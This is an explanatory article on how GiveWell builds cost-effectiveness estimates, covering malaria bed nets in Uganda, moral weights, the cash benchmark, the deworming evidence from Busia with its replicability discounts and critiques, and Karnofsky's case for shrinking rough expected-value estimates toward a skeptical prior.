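# Cost-effectiveness analysis from global health to speculative causes such as AI safety

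## How GiveWell turns evidence into a cost-effectiveness figure

Cost-effectiveness analysis estimates how much good a program does per dollar. The analyst states inputs, such as how many people a disease kills, how far a treatment cuts that number and what the treatment costs to deliver, and combines them into a single figure that can be compared with the figures for other programs. GiveWell, a US nonprofit that recommends charities to donors, uses the method to choose among programs in low-income countries. According to its *Metrics Report 2025*, GiveWell directed $427 million to charities in the year to January 2026 and expected that money to save about 86,000 lives.

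Since the 2000s, people have built models with the same structure for work whose results nobody can observe in time, such as preventing human extinction, AI safety research, and AI policy. The method has the most evidence behind it in global health, and GiveWell's model for mosquito nets in Uganda contains nearly every part that people copied or replaced in the later models.

According to GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, most of its models come down to three quantities: the burden of a problem, the program's effect on that burden, and the cost of delivering the program.

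good done per dollar = burden × effect ÷ cost

Programs do different kinds of good, so GiveWell converts each outcome into "units of value". One unit is the good done by doubling one very poor person's consumption for a year. The number of units GiveWell assigns to an outcome is its moral weight. GiveWell then divides a program's units per dollar by a benchmark of about 0.003, which is the number of units produced per dollar by giving cash to very poor people. A program at "10x" does ten times as much good per dollar as the benchmark.

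### Bed nets in Uganda

Insecticide-treated nets hang over beds and kill or repel the mosquitoes that carry malaria. The Against Malaria Foundation, a charity, buys them, and national malaria programs hand them out in mass campaigns, usually every three years. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) estimates what an arbitrary $1 million would achieve in Uganda.

Delivering one net costs $4.25, excluding the Ugandan government's staff time. GiveWell assumes that households use 63% of the nets, that 1.8 people sleep under each net in use, and that 17% of those people are under five, the age at which malaria kills most often. Dividing $4.25 by these three numbers gives about $22 for each young child who sleeps under a net, so $1 million covers roughly 45,000 children. Nets also tear, go missing and lose their insecticide. From field studies of one common brand,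 GiveWell estimates that a net gives 98% of the protection seen in the original trials in its first year, 77% in its second and 52% in its third. After deductions for flimsier brands and for households that already own nets, this adds up to about 2 years of protection at the trial level. The $1 million therefore buys about 89,000 child-years of protection.

GiveWell takes the effect of nets from a 2018 review by Pryce and colleagues for Cochrane, an organization that pools the results of medical trials. The review covers 23 randomized trials, and the five that measured malaria cases against a group without nets found 45% fewer cases. That average includes everyone who was offered a net, but only about 70% of them slept under one, so GiveWell divides 45% by 70% to get 64% for actual users. It then reduces this figure by 11% because mosquitoes have grown resistant to the insecticide, by 5%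 because published studies tend to overstate effects, and by another 5% for differences between the trials and current campaigns. This leaves a 51% reduction in cases. GiveWell assumes that deaths fall in the same proportion, which is plausible, since the same review found that nets cut child deaths from all causes by 17%.

To estimate the burden of malaria, GiveWell starts with the Global Burden of Disease project, which produces statistical estimates of what people die of in each country. The project estimates that malaria kills 0.24% of Ugandan children under five each year. Malaria also weakens children who then die of something else, so GiveWell adds 0.75 of these indirect deaths for every direct one, a figure it calls highly uncertain. That brings the rate to 0.41%. About 70% of young children in Uganda already sleep under nets, which lowers the national rate, and GiveWell needs the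 rate for those who don't. Dividing 0.41% by (1 − 0.70 × 0.51) gives 0.64% a year.

Multiplying the pieces gives the deaths averted:

89,000 child-years × 0.64% × 51% ≈ 294 deaths

The rounded inputs shown here give 290 deaths averted; GiveWell's unrounded inputs give 294, at a cost of about $3,400 each. At a moral weight of 116 for a young child's death from malaria, averting 294 deaths is worth about 34,000 units of value, or 10 times the benchmark.

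GiveWell then adds other benefits. Nets avert another 70 deaths among older children and adults, valued at 73 units each, but the larger addition is income. Two studies of malaria eradication, Bleakley (2010) on the Americas and Cutler and colleagues (2010) on India, found that people who grew up with less malaria earned or spent more as adults. Taken at face value, they imply 2.15% more income for each childhood case averted. GiveWell distrusts this evidence because it is old, not randomized, and shows gains only for men. It applies a replicability adjustment that counts only 30% of the reported effect, and a further small deduction leaves 0.6%.

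A 0.6% rise in income lasts a working life, so it adds up even though it is small next to a death. GiveWell measures income on a logarithmic scale, on which a 0.6% rise is worth a little under one hundredth of a doubling. It counts that gain over 40 years of work, starting ten years from now, discounts the future at 4% a year, and doubles the result because earners share with their families. Each averted case is then worth 0.23 units. The nets avert about 80,000 childhood cases, so income gains contribute 18,551 units, or 32% of the modeled benefit, compared with 39,269 from all the deaths averted. GiveWell is "nervous" that such a speculative effect accounts for so much of the total.

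To finish this stage, GiveWell adds 38% for effects it chose not to model separately, mainly savings on medical treatment and the prevention of stillbirths and non-fatal illness. It then subtracts 4% for weaknesses in the Against Malaria Foundation's surveys. The total is 76,545 units per $1 million.

### What would have happened without the money

This estimate would overstate the good done if the nets would have arrived anyway. Economists call what would have happened without the grant the counterfactual, and GiveWell has to estimate it at two points.

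Some families who received nets might have found them elsewhere. GiveWell's December 2023 model did not correct for this separately. It relied on trials in which 5% to 10% of people in the control groups had nets, and in effect assumed that the same share would have them today without the campaign. GiveWell acknowledged that 20% was more likely, which would lower the result by about a tenth. *Against Malaria Foundation*, GiveWell's write-up of a $96 million grant from December 2024, includes an explicit correction. For Nigeria, GiveWell estimated that 22% of the children reached would have slept under a net without the campaign, and excluded them before counting deaths.

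The Global Fund and the US President's Malaria Initiative also finance net campaigns across Africa. If one of them would have paid for Uganda's nets, a donor's money only frees theirs for something else. GiveWell calls this "funging", from "fungible", and put the chance of it in Uganda at 40%. It estimated that the other funders' next-best projects do about a fifth as much good per dollar as nets. If funging occurs, a donor who gives $1 million to nets has in effect funded $1 million of those weaker projects, and 61,112 of the 76,545 units are lost. Forty percent of 61,112 is 24,445, so funging reduces the total by 32%.

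GiveWell makes a matching correction for resources the campaign draws in. The campaign uses about $47,000 worth of Ugandan officials' time and other resources, which might have done some good elsewhere. This correction is only 0.19%.

About 52,000 units remain, or 15.5x the benchmark, and the cost per death averted rises to about $5,000.

In December 2023, GiveWell also published a simplified table for the same program, copied from a model it had not yet finished, with a result of 18x. The table lists 65,838 children reached at $22 each, which cannot be right for a $1 million grant, since $1 million at that price reaches about 45,000. Using the larger number would give about 403 deaths averted, compared with 294 in the finished model. The table is still useful for its range. GiveWell's staff chose a low and a high value for each input, the 25th and 75th percentiles of what they thought plausible,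 and a computer drew thousands of random combinations. The middle half of the results ran from 7x to 27x.

In the finished model GiveWell varied one input at a time. The ranges are the staff's own judgments.

| Input for Uganda | Best guess | Plausible range (25th to 75th percentile) | Final figure across that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per young child under a net | $22.15 | $19 to $30 | 18x to 11x |
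| Years of protection per net | 2 | 1.5 to 2.3 | 12x to 18x |
| Yearly malaria death rate without nets | 0.64% | 0.3% to 0.9% | 8x to 21x |
| Cut in malaria deaths from using a net | 51% | 45% to 58% | 14x to 17x |
| Share of benefit from later income | 32% | 19% to 42% | 13x to 18x |
| Loss to funging | 32% | 58% to 14% | 20x to 10x, from smallest loss to largest |

The cost-effectiveness figure is most sensitive to the death rate and the behavior of other funders, and no trial can settle either. It is least sensitive to the estimated effect of the net, which is based on randomized trials. So even in global health, much of the uncertainty comes from inputs that experiments don't measure.

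### Where the moral weights come from

GiveWell counts a child's death as 116 times as bad as forgoing a doubled income for a year, a value judgment that malaria research cannot show to be correct. GiveWell (2025) describes how the organization arrived at its weights piecemeal.

At first the weights came from the staff, who each proposed values after reading philosophy, accounts of government practice and studies of how much people will pay to avoid risk. As of early 2019, averting a child's death counted for 48 units and averting an adult's counted for 85. The staff knew the models well but knew little about the lives they were valuing, and the weights shifted as staff members joined and left.

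GiveWell therefore paid the research firm IDinsight to survey people whose circumstances were closer to those of the people its programs help. *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* describes interviews with 1,820 people on low incomes in Ghana and Kenya in 2018 and 2019. Interviewers asked how much respondents valued a lower risk of death, and had them choose between a program that would save lives in their community and one that would give out cash. Respondents valued averting deaths more highly than GiveWell's staff did. They also placed more value on saving young children than adults, while the staff had done the opposite. GiveWell changed its weights for averting a young child's death and an adult's death to 100 each.

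Many respondents in the survey chose to save lives however much cash the interviewers offered as the alternative. Such an answer implies either no exchange rate between lives and cash or an infinite one, so any finite weight an analyst draws from it depends partly on the analyst's judgment. In 2025, IDinsight tested in Kenya and India whether people had misunderstood the question, using comprehension checks, time to think and rewards for accuracy. Many respondents still put lives first, and when asked why, many of them cited moral principles. The Kenyan results were also fairly close to those from 2019, which makes simple confusion a less likely explanation.

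GiveWell based the finer differences by age on three other sources. It gave 60% of the weight to a 2020 survey that asked about 70 of its largest donors how they valued deaths at different ages, 30% to the standard count of years of life lost, and 10% to the views of one staff member near the median. It then scaled the resulting curve to keep the average of 100 from the African survey. On the present curve, a newborn's death counts for 84 units, a five-year-old's for 134, a forty-year-old's for 86, and that of someone over eighty for 12. The malaria weights of 116 and 73 are averages along this curve at the ages when malaria kills.

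GiveWell says it does not find this satisfactory, since the weights rest on "a number of ad hoc projects and practical adjustments" and lack a clear rationale. The choice of weights affects grants. GiveWell calculates that if it doubled the value of consumption and kept the benchmark fixed, a life-saving program would rise from 10x to 12x, because the children it saves also earn more later. A program that raises incomes would rise from 6x to 12x, so the two would rate equally without any new facts about either.

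### The benchmark and its redefinition in 2025

For years, GiveWell used GiveDirectly's cash transfer program as its benchmark and expressed the cost-effectiveness of every other program as a multiple of "cash". GiveDirectly, a charity, sends poor households in Africa one-off transfers of about $1,000 by mobile phone, with no conditions.

GiveWell's *GiveDirectly's Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024) estimates that GiveDirectly's main program is three to four times as cost-effective as GiveWell had thought. The main reason for the change was a randomized study in Kenya by Egger and colleagues (2022), which found that cash recipients' spending raises consumption in nearby households that received nothing. At face value, the neighbors' gains would be about 1.8 times the recipients' gains. GiveWell thought this surprisingly large and valued them at only 60% to 70% of the recipients' gains.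 Walker and colleagues (2025) found a 45% fall in deaths of young children in the same experiment, and GiveWell halved that effect in its estimate. In Rwanda, GiveWell now estimates that $1 million in transfers yields 5,736 units for the recipients, 3,630 for their neighbors, 837 from deaths averted and 818 from everything else, for a total 3.3 times the old figure.

GiveWell kept its benchmark at about 0.003 units per dollar, or one unit for roughly $300, but changed how it is defined. If the benchmark had moved with GiveDirectly, every other program's multiple would have dropped to a third or a quarter of its previous value. Since November 2025, the benchmark has been the cost of doubling consumption for someone who lives on $2.15 a day, at 2017 prices and adjusted for what money buys locally (GiveWell, 2026). It excludes gains to neighbors and to health. GiveWell says it chose the new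 definition partly because the result would match the old one.

Old and new multiples therefore remain comparable, but the phrase "times as good as cash" is now misleading. Nets in Uganda, for example, are rated at 15.5x but are only about four or five times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly's program on current estimates. The revision also shows how far off such a figure can be. GiveDirectly's transfers had several randomized trials behind them, and GiveWell still raised its estimate by a factor of three to four when it counted effects the earlier model had left out.

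### What the method needs from the world

GiveWell calls its figures "extremely rough" and warns readers not to take them literally. It uses them to find large differences between programs and to see which ones meet its funding bar, the lowest estimate at which it will make a grant. The bar was 6x in May 2026. When two estimates are close, GiveWell relies heavily on other factors, such as an organization's track record. The evidence therefore has to be good enough to distinguish 15x from 3x, but it does not have to be good enough to distinguish 15x from 14x, and the evidence for nets is not.

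Even that modest task depends on several facts about the world. The program must be one that researchers can try out repeatedly, with a comparison group, and for nets they did so in 23 trials between 1985 and 2002. Where GiveWell lacks such trials, as with malaria and adult income, it cuts the reported effect by 70% on judgment alone. (Its cut for deworming pills is deeper still.)

The cost-effectiveness figure also depends on a measure of the disease burden. Malaria death rates come from models, because many of the countries concerned keep poor records of why people die, but there is more than one set of estimates to compare. The World Health Organization's figure for malaria deaths was 17% below that of the Global Burden of Disease project in 2019, and a change of method in 2021 narrowed the gap. GiveWell's plausible range for Uganda is wide, spanning a factor of three, but nets remain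 well ahead of the benchmark throughout it.

Unit costs are the most reliable of the inputs because they are based on net prices and campaign budgets. Delivering one net costs about $4 to $6 across the countries in the model. The main weakness is that GiveWell lacks permission to publish some of these prices and budgets, so outsiders cannot fully check the calculation.

Outcomes must also occur soon enough to be measured. No trial of nets in the review followed people for more than two years, which was long enough to record illness and deaths among children. The trials were too short to measure the income benefit, which begins ten years after someone receives a net and lasts for another forty. GiveWell therefore has to estimate that effect from eradication campaigns of the early and mid-twentieth century.

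Finally, a funder can check its estimates after making a grant. An evaluation of a 2021 grant to Fortify Health, which adds iron to flour, found the program about twice as cost-effective as projected, and GiveWell renewed its support with $10 million. In 2025 GiveWell made 18 grants, worth about $39 million, to gather information for later decisions, according to its *Investing in Information for Greater Future Impact*. It has followed up less on its grants for nets. GiveWell has directed over $230 million to the Against Malaria Foundation since 2014, but when it approved the $96 million grant in December 2024, it acknowledged that it had not followed up extensively on most of its earlier grants there. It planned fuller reviews from 2025.

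## Deworming: a model that rests on one experiment

GiveWell's case for deworming depends mostly on one experiment, in 75 primary schools in western Kenya, whereas for bed nets it could draw on 23 randomized trials. Deworming programs give every child in a school or district pills that kill parasitic worms. They don't test children first, because treatment costs about $1 per child and a test costs more. Worms seldom kill, so lives saved add little to the estimate. Nearly all the benefit in the model is extra income that GiveWell expects dewormed children to earn as adults.

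### The schools in Busia

In 1998 a nonprofit began handing out deworming pills in Busia, a farming district where more than 90% of pupils had worms. It lacked the money and staff to start in every school at once, and the economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer used the delay as an experiment. The organizers listed the schools by area and enrollment and assigned every third one to the same group. Group 1 got pills from 1998, group 2 from 1999 and group 3 from 2001. The groups looked similar at the start, although the assignment was not strictly random. Groups 1 and 2 form the treatment group, whose pupils were offered deworming for an average of 2.41 more years than those in group 3, the control group. About 75% of the treatment group took the pills, compared with under 5% of the control group.

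Miguel and Kremer reported in 2004 that absences from school had fallen by a quarter. The income results come from *Twenty-year economic impacts of deworming* (Hamory, Miguel and colleagues, 2021), which followed a random sample of about 7,500 pupils into adulthood. Interviewers surveyed them roughly 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment, tracing those who had moved to Nairobi or elsewhere. In the last round they reached 84% of those still alive, a very high share for a study of this length.

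Over the three rounds, the treatment group earned $80 a year more than the control group, or 6.5%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 30% of the time. Consumption per person, which the team measured in detail only in the last two rounds, was $305 a year higher, or 14%, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. People who had been older than 12 at the start consumed 46% more than their counterparts in the control group. Those who had been younger consumed 8% less, though that difference could easily be due to chance. The team had predicted that age would make little difference by then.

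GiveWell pools these results into one number, a rise of 0.109 in the logarithm of income, or about 11.5%. Taken round by round, the effect on earnings declines:

| Years after treatment | Extra yearly earnings, treatment group | Yearly earnings, control group | Effect on log earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 | $87 | $330 | 0.234 |
| About 15 | $83 | $1,165 | 0.069 |
| About 20 | $85 | $2,133 | 0.039 |

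The gain in dollars hardly changed, but the control group's earnings rose more than sixfold, so the same $85 became a smaller share of income, which is what a logarithmic scale measures. Some of that growth may not be real. Alex Cohen, a senior researcher at GiveWell, points out that many participants were still at school during the first of these surveys, and that it left out farm profits, unlike the later ones. The effect on consumption also fell, from 0.30 in the 15-year survey to 0.09 in the 20-year survey.

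### From 10.9% to 1.4%

GiveWell does not accept the 0.109 as it stands and lowers it with a replicability adjustment. *Mass Deworming Replicability Adjustment* (2022), by the charity evaluator SoGive, explains that such an adjustment estimates the pooled result researchers would get if they could run 100 perfect trials in the same place.

GiveWell's answer has three steps, which Cohen sets out. Before looking at the income data from Busia, GiveWell would have expected deworming there to raise income by about 1%. This is its prior. The surveys then found a gain of about 10%. GiveWell moves its estimate from the prior toward the finding and stops at about 1.4%. The adjustment is the ratio of that best guess to the pooled effect:

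1.4% ÷ 10.9% ≈ 13%

The best guess lies only about 4% of the way from the prior to the finding, because the income data are noisy and the prior is firm.

GiveWell's staff used more than one method to reach a figure of this kind. The most explicit one considers each mechanism separately, and a 2018 staff memo, *Deworming replicability adjustment (JS)*, contains an early version. The memo lists the ways deworming might raise income, estimates each from short-term evidence, and then updates each estimate on the Busia income data, which at that time put the effect at 0.143.

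The author considered three routes by which deworming might raise income, through weight, cognition and schooling, and derived an adjustment from each. Trials suggested that deworming makes children very slightly heavier, and twin studies suggested that early growth slightly raises adult earnings. Together these implied an income gain of 0.54% and an adjustment of 4%. Trials of cognition found no effect on test scores, but they were so imprecise that they could have missed a real one, and the adjustment for this route was 14%. The adjustment for schooling was 16%, based on an extra 0.15 years of school completed, a result that also came from Busia and could be due to chance. The author used 16%, the highest of the three, reasoning that only one of the routes has to be real.

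Two features of this method are suspect. Cognition yields a higher estimate than weight largely because the short-term trials rule out fewer possible effects on cognition, which lets the income data raise the estimate more. The prior also relies partly on schooling in Busia, so it is not independent of the experiment it is meant to temper.

The other two methods are less formal. In one, staff combine a series of intuitive numerical predictions based on things like how often similar studies replicate. In the other, they read all the evidence and choose a figure. According to SoGive, GiveWell's later mechanisms calculation gave 15%, which GiveWell lowered to 13% by also factoring in the informal methods. SoGive also found an apparent arithmetic error in the weight calculation, and correcting it lowers the 15% to 12.7%. In an older version of GiveWell's model, staff members each entered their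 own adjustment. Most chose 11%, but the entries ranged from 7% to 25%.

### How the multiple follows the adjustment

In GiveWell's model, a small income gain of 1.4% a year begins eight years after treatment and lasts for 40 years. Cohen gives its present value as 0.115 on a log scale where a doubling of income is 0.69, so the gain is worth about a sixth of a doubling.

Flooding during the El Niño of 1997 and 1998 helped make worms exceptionally common in Busia, so GiveWell also scales the benefit down for places where children carry fewer of them. In 2017 the median staff member counted only 14% of the Busia effect for this reason. A sixth of a doubling times 14% is about 0.023 units of value, for a treatment that costs around $1. That is roughly 8 times the benchmark of 0.003 units per dollar.

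These are crude inputs. GiveWell's full model uses worm counts and costs for each program and adds small amounts for benefits such as less anemia. According to Lewit-Mendes, Joshi and colleagues, who reviewed it for SoGive in 2022, the result was 12x to 19x, depending on the charity. Because the replicability adjustment multiplies almost the entire benefit, the final figure moves nearly in proportion to it:

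| Replicability adjustment | Income gain in Busia | Multiple of the benchmark, lowest to highest charity |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 5x to 7x |
| 13% (GiveWell) | 1.4% | 12x to 19x |
| 30% | 3.3% | 28x to 44x |
| 100% (no discount) | 10.9% | 92x to 146x |

Neither alternative is far-fetched, since 5% is close to what the 2018 memo derived from weight gain alone and 30% is the figure GiveWell applies to the old studies of malaria and adult income. At 5%, every deworming charity would have fallen below the 10x funding bar that GiveWell used in 2022. At 30%, each would have reached almost three times that bar and been rated more cost-effective than nets in Uganda.

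If the model uses only the 1% prior and ignores the survey of the pupils' incomes, the result is roughly 9x to 13x, not far below the published range. SoGive ran a similar test and found that deworming stayed competitive with SoGive's own benchmark without the Busia income data. So the experiment is the reason to consider adult income at all, but most of the final figure comes from the prior and the price of the pills.

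### The reanalyses of 2015 and Roodman's defense

In July 2015 two teams published reanalyses of Miguel and Kremer's data on school attendance, and the dispute became known as the "worm wars". GiveWell replied the same month in *New deworming reanalyses and Cochrane review*.

Aiken and colleagues reran the original analysis and found coding errors. The most serious was that Miguel and Kremer's code counted only the 12 nearest schools when estimating spillovers. Worms spread through soil and water, so treating one school may protect children at others. Correcting the errors reduced the total effect on attendance from 7.5 percentage points to 3.9, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. GiveWell accepted the correction but noted that the loss of significance came from including schools 3 to 6 kilometers away, and that the effect remained statistically significant when only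 schools within 3 kilometers were counted.

Davey and colleagues analyzed the data as epidemiologists usually would, one year at a time. They estimated that treatment raised the odds of attending by 48% in the first year and 23% in the second, though only the second result was statistically significant. When they combined the two years, the estimated increase was 82%, higher than in either year alone, which they took as a sign of bias. GiveWell thought they might well be right about the size of the effect, but still took the two yearly results together as evidence that treatment raised attendance.

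The Cochrane review of deworming, updated at the same time, was more damaging. It concluded that treating everyone does not improve children's average nutrition, hemoglobin, cognition, school performance or survival. It also left out the long-term follow-ups from Busia, because the control schools had eventually received the pills. GiveWell objected that this rule would exclude nearly all long-term research, since researchers often have an ethical obligation to treat the control group eventually.

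GiveWell pointed out that none of the critics had challenged the income results. But it conceded that if attendance rose by less than Miguel and Kremer had thought and health barely changed, it was hard to explain how income could have risen by a tenth. It recommended deworming anyway because the pills were so cheap. At the time, the follow-up study estimated $55 of benefit per child for $1.07 of cost, so deworming could be worthwhile even if that estimate was much too high.

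David Roodman, a senior adviser to GiveWell, answered the reviewers at more length in *How thin the reed?* (January 2017). He compared three reviews that supposedly disagreed about whether deworming makes children heavier. Their average estimates were 0.08, 0.09 and 0.134 kg, with wide and overlapping margins of error, so he concluded that all three supported an estimate of about 0.1 kg. In trials that treated only children with confirmed infections, the gain was 0.75 kg. This makes sense if the pills help only infected children, because mass programs also treat uninfected children, which lowers the average gain. Serious infections were also about twice as common in Busia as in the trials behind the 0.134 kg estimate.

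Other evidence from Busia supports him. Roodman found that the wage gains were concentrated among pupils from low-lying schools near Lake Victoria, where worms probably spread more easily. Ozier (2018), cited by SoGive, studied children who were too young for school when the program began. Ten years later, those in treated communities did better on cognitive tests. The effect was twice as large for children with siblings at school, which chance differences between treated and untreated schools would not explain.

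All this makes it more likely that the effect in Busia was real, but it is less help in judging a program somewhere else today. Roodman estimated that children in areas served by one GiveWell-recommended charity, Deworm the World, carried about 16% as many worm eggs as Busia's pupils. For another, the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, the figure was about 7%, which suggested to him that GiveWell should halve its estimate for that charity. He thought GiveWell's overall approach was reasonable but was uneasy about judging a whole cause from one study, and called for more research.

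### Whether the gain fades

The Happier Lives Institute, which looks for cost-effective ways to increase happiness, raised a different objection in *Deworming and decay* (2022), that GiveWell assumed a constant income gain for 40 years although the effect had shrunk from one survey to the next. The institute fitted a curve to the pooled figures and found that the effect fell by about 12% a year. If the effect keeps falling at that rate, the total benefit is 60% smaller, and most of the deworming charities fall below 10x.

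GiveWell's staff told the institute in conversation that they had a strong prior that the effect was constant, and that they had already discounted the results by 87%. The institute found neither answer persuasive. It could not tell which doubts the 87% covered, and it saw no sense in adjusting one part of a model to make up for a known problem in another. If the analysis depended almost entirely on prior beliefs, it argued, GiveWell should state them openly and defend them.

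In his 2023 reply, Cohen gave 50% weight to the view that the surveys are three noisy measurements of one constant effect, which has a present value of 0.115. He gave the other 50% to the view that the effect really changes over time. For that view, he took the pooled effect in each round (0.234, 0.185 and 0.066) and shrank each one separately toward the 1% prior, which left gains of about 1.6%, 1.5% and 1.3%. He extended that slow decline to year 40 and got a present value of 0.093. The average of the two present values is about 10% below GiveWell's original figure, and GiveWell adopted a 10% cut.

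Even if GiveWell were certain that the effect decays, this method would lower the estimate by only 19%, compared with the institute's 60%. The gap comes from the order of the steps. The institute let the effect decay as measured and then applied the 13% adjustment. Cohen applied the prior first, and because the prior is constant over time, this flattened most of the decline before he projected the effect forward.

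Which procedure is better therefore depends on whether it is reasonable to expect a constant effect. Cohen checked ten long-term studies of childhood programs and conditions. Three suggested that effects on income shrink with age, two suggested that they grow, and five were mixed. He called this a shallow review and said that a prior that effects decay would justify a steeper cut. The institute had found fading effects in its earlier work on cash transfers and psychotherapy. The 10% is a compromise between two readings of three noisy surveys and is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

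### Gains that other workers may pay for

Lewit-Mendes and colleagues accepted the experiment's results and asked where the extra income came from. Deworming might have made children only slightly more productive but still helped them win better jobs that would otherwise have gone to other people, whom the team called "economic losers". Comparing treated and untreated schools cannot reveal this, because a job that moves from one person to another shows up as a gain for the treatment group. Such displacement would also explain why pills with so little effect on health appeared to have a large effect on earnings.

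SoGive's correction uses the sources of the extra earnings. In the surveys, wages were $81 higher in the treatment group and profits from self-employment were $41 higher. SoGive counted only the profits as new production:

10.9% × 41 ÷ (41 + 81) ≈ 3.7%

Replacing 10.9% with 3.7% as the finding from Busia lowered the replicability adjustment from 12.7% to 8.6%. Other changes lowered it to 7.2%. The most important was weighting the three mechanisms by the precision of their estimates, which gave weight gain most of the influence. SoGive's final range was 6x to 10x, compared with GiveWell's 12x to 19x. GiveWell's model deducted only 3% for economic losers.

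A commenter on SoGive's *Economic losers* objected that the number of good jobs in an area is not fixed. More capable workers can attract employers or start businesses that hire others. SoGive's split is also imprecise in both directions, since a new shop can take customers from an old one and a higher wage can reflect better work. The team acknowledged that others could reasonably disagree with its method. Its concern is still fair. GiveWell now counts the gains to neighbors from cash transfers, which it once left out, and SoGive asks for similar attention to the people around those who benefit from deworming, who might lose out.

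### Off the list of top charities

In August 2022, GiveWell removed all four deworming programs from its list of top charities. The END Fund, Evidence Action, SCI Foundation and Sightsavers ran the programs (Green 2022, *GiveWell drops four deworming programs*). GiveDirectly left the list too. GiveWell kept four charities: the Against Malaria Foundation, Malaria Consortium, Helen Keller International's vitamin A program, and New Incentives.

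GiveWell had concluded that most donors who consult such a list want programs that do a lot of good per dollar and are also fairly sure to work. Until then, a high average benefit per dollar had been enough, even if the program might well achieve nothing. Evidence Action, which runs Deworm the World, described the new list as one of "surer bets". GiveWell's estimates had not changed, and it later added to its page on the program, *Evidence Action's Deworm the World Initiative* (2021), that the move did not reflect any change in its view of deworming.

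Deworming stayed eligible for GiveWell's All Grants Fund, which has no such confidence requirement, and GiveWell said it expected to keep recommending deworming grants where it found cost-effective funding gaps. It has since reviewed its support for deworming in India. Since the 2022 change, donors who want reassurance can give to the four programs on the list, while those who will accept a large chance of no effect in exchange for a high average effect can still fund deworming through GiveWell.

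### New results from the same schools

The original pupils now have children of their own. In *Intergenerational Child Mortality Impacts of Deworming*, Walker, Asman and colleagues (2026) compared about 10,000 of those children according to which school the parent had attended. In the control group, 74 per 1,000 died before the age of five. The treatment group had 17 fewer deaths per 1,000, a 23% reduction. The estimated reduction stays between 14 and 21 per 1,000 when the team changes the weights, control variables or sample.

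At face value, this effect is enormous. Seventeen fewer deaths per 1,000 births is worth about 2 units of value per birth, at the weight GiveWell gives to a young child's death from malaria, and would come from a few dollars' worth of pills taken a generation earlier. David Reinstein notes in a summary for The Unjournal, which organizes public reviews of research, that standard analyses of deworming count only the people who took the pills. One of the two anonymous reviewers he quotes called the results "highly credible" but pointed out that the team had registered child health as a secondary outcome, and that the working paper lacked the promised corrections for testing many outcomes at once.

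The mechanism is again unclear. Walker and colleagues could attribute 13% of the fall in deaths to changes in the parents' lives, such as smaller families, more schooling, higher income, city living and greater use of clinics. Adding miscarriages, which were less common among treated women, raised the share to 72%, but that estimate came from a much smaller sample and didn't explain why treated women had fewer miscarriages. These children's parents also attended the same 75 schools, so if an accident of time or place produced the income result, it could have produced this one too. Anyone who discounts the income result by 87% therefore has reason to discount the mortality result as well.

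A fifth round of the survey will provide detailed data on consumption, and Cohen expects GiveWell to update its model when the results arrive. The research team had registered an analysis plan for part of that round by September 2025. The change may be small. If the pooled effect on income were half as large, and GiveWell weighted it against the prior as before, its best guess would fall from 1.4% to about 1.2%.

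## Pulling rough estimates toward a skeptical prior

GiveWell discounted the income gains from deworming by weighing them against its prior. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky had made the general case for this in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (August 2011). He argued that nobody should believe an estimate of a charity's cost-effectiveness until they have combined it with a prior.

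Karnofsky was criticizing donors who multiplied guesses together and gave to whichever charity scored highest. This calculation gives an expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. These donors often defended their rough inputs as unbiased, meaning the result was as likely to be too low as too high. Karnofsky thought this defense failed, and his simplest example was a choice between two restaurants. One has 3 reviews that average 5 stars, and the other has 200 that average 4.75. Most people would pick the second, although nothing suggests that the three reviewers were biased. Perfect restaurants are rare, so three perfect reviews are probably luck.

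BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, deals with this by treating each beer as if it already had ten reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. Three five-star reviews then bring a new beer to 3.97, while a hundred bring it to 4.88.

### The formula

Charities don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky used a measure of uncertainty instead. He described both the prior and the error in the estimate with normal distributions, the familiar bell curves, whose width is the standard deviation. The variance is the standard deviation squared. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. The adjusted value is the average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted by one over its variance:

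adjusted value = (prior ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance)

Karnofsky put the average charity at 0 and set the standard deviation of the prior to 1. Suppose someone estimates that a charity scores 10. If the error in that estimate has a standard deviation of 1, the adjusted value is 5, halfway between the prior's mean and the estimate. If the error has a standard deviation of 10, the adjusted value is about 0.1. GiveWell's figure for deworming moved only 4% of the way from the prior to the finding, which by the same calculation implies an error with a standard deviation about five times the prior's.

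### Why a larger promise can count for less

Philosophers use the story of Pascal's mugging to show what can go wrong with expected values. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues a version in which a stranger in a dark alley claims magical powers and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life for his wallet. Pascal doubts him, but the stranger can always name a larger reward. If Pascal multiplies the reward by a fixed probability, however small, a large enough reward will make him hand over his wallet.

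Karnofsky's answer was to let the error grow with the promise. Suppose that someone promises X, and that the estimate is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X. The error then has a standard deviation of X and a variance of X². With a prior of 0 and a prior variance of 1, the formula becomes

adjusted value = (X ÷ X²) ÷ (1 + 1 ÷ X²) = X ÷ (X² + 1)

An estimate of 10 shrinks to 10 ÷ 101, or about 0.1, while an estimate of 100 shrinks to 100 ÷ 10,001, or about 0.01. The second estimate is ten times as large, but its variance is a hundred times as large, so it gets only about a hundredth of the weight. The adjusted value peaks at 0.5, when the estimate is 1.

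A flat discount does not have this effect. Someone who thinks a claimed value of X has a 99.99% chance of being worthless still values it at 0.0001X. If X is a million, that is 100, whereas Karnofsky's formula gives about one millionth. Karnofsky thought that donors who cut their estimates by such round percentages felt they were being conservative but were not nearly conservative enough.

Later that year, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* extended the model to several independent estimates of the same charity, each equal to X with an error of X. With K estimates, the adjusted value is KX ÷ (X² + K), which is at most half the square root of K. The maximum is therefore 0.5 with one estimate and 5 with a hundred. Karnofsky concluded that when information is poor, a donor does better to check the case for a charity from new angles than to refine the estimate. He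 warned that separate cost-effectiveness models are rarely independent, because they tend to share data and simplifications.

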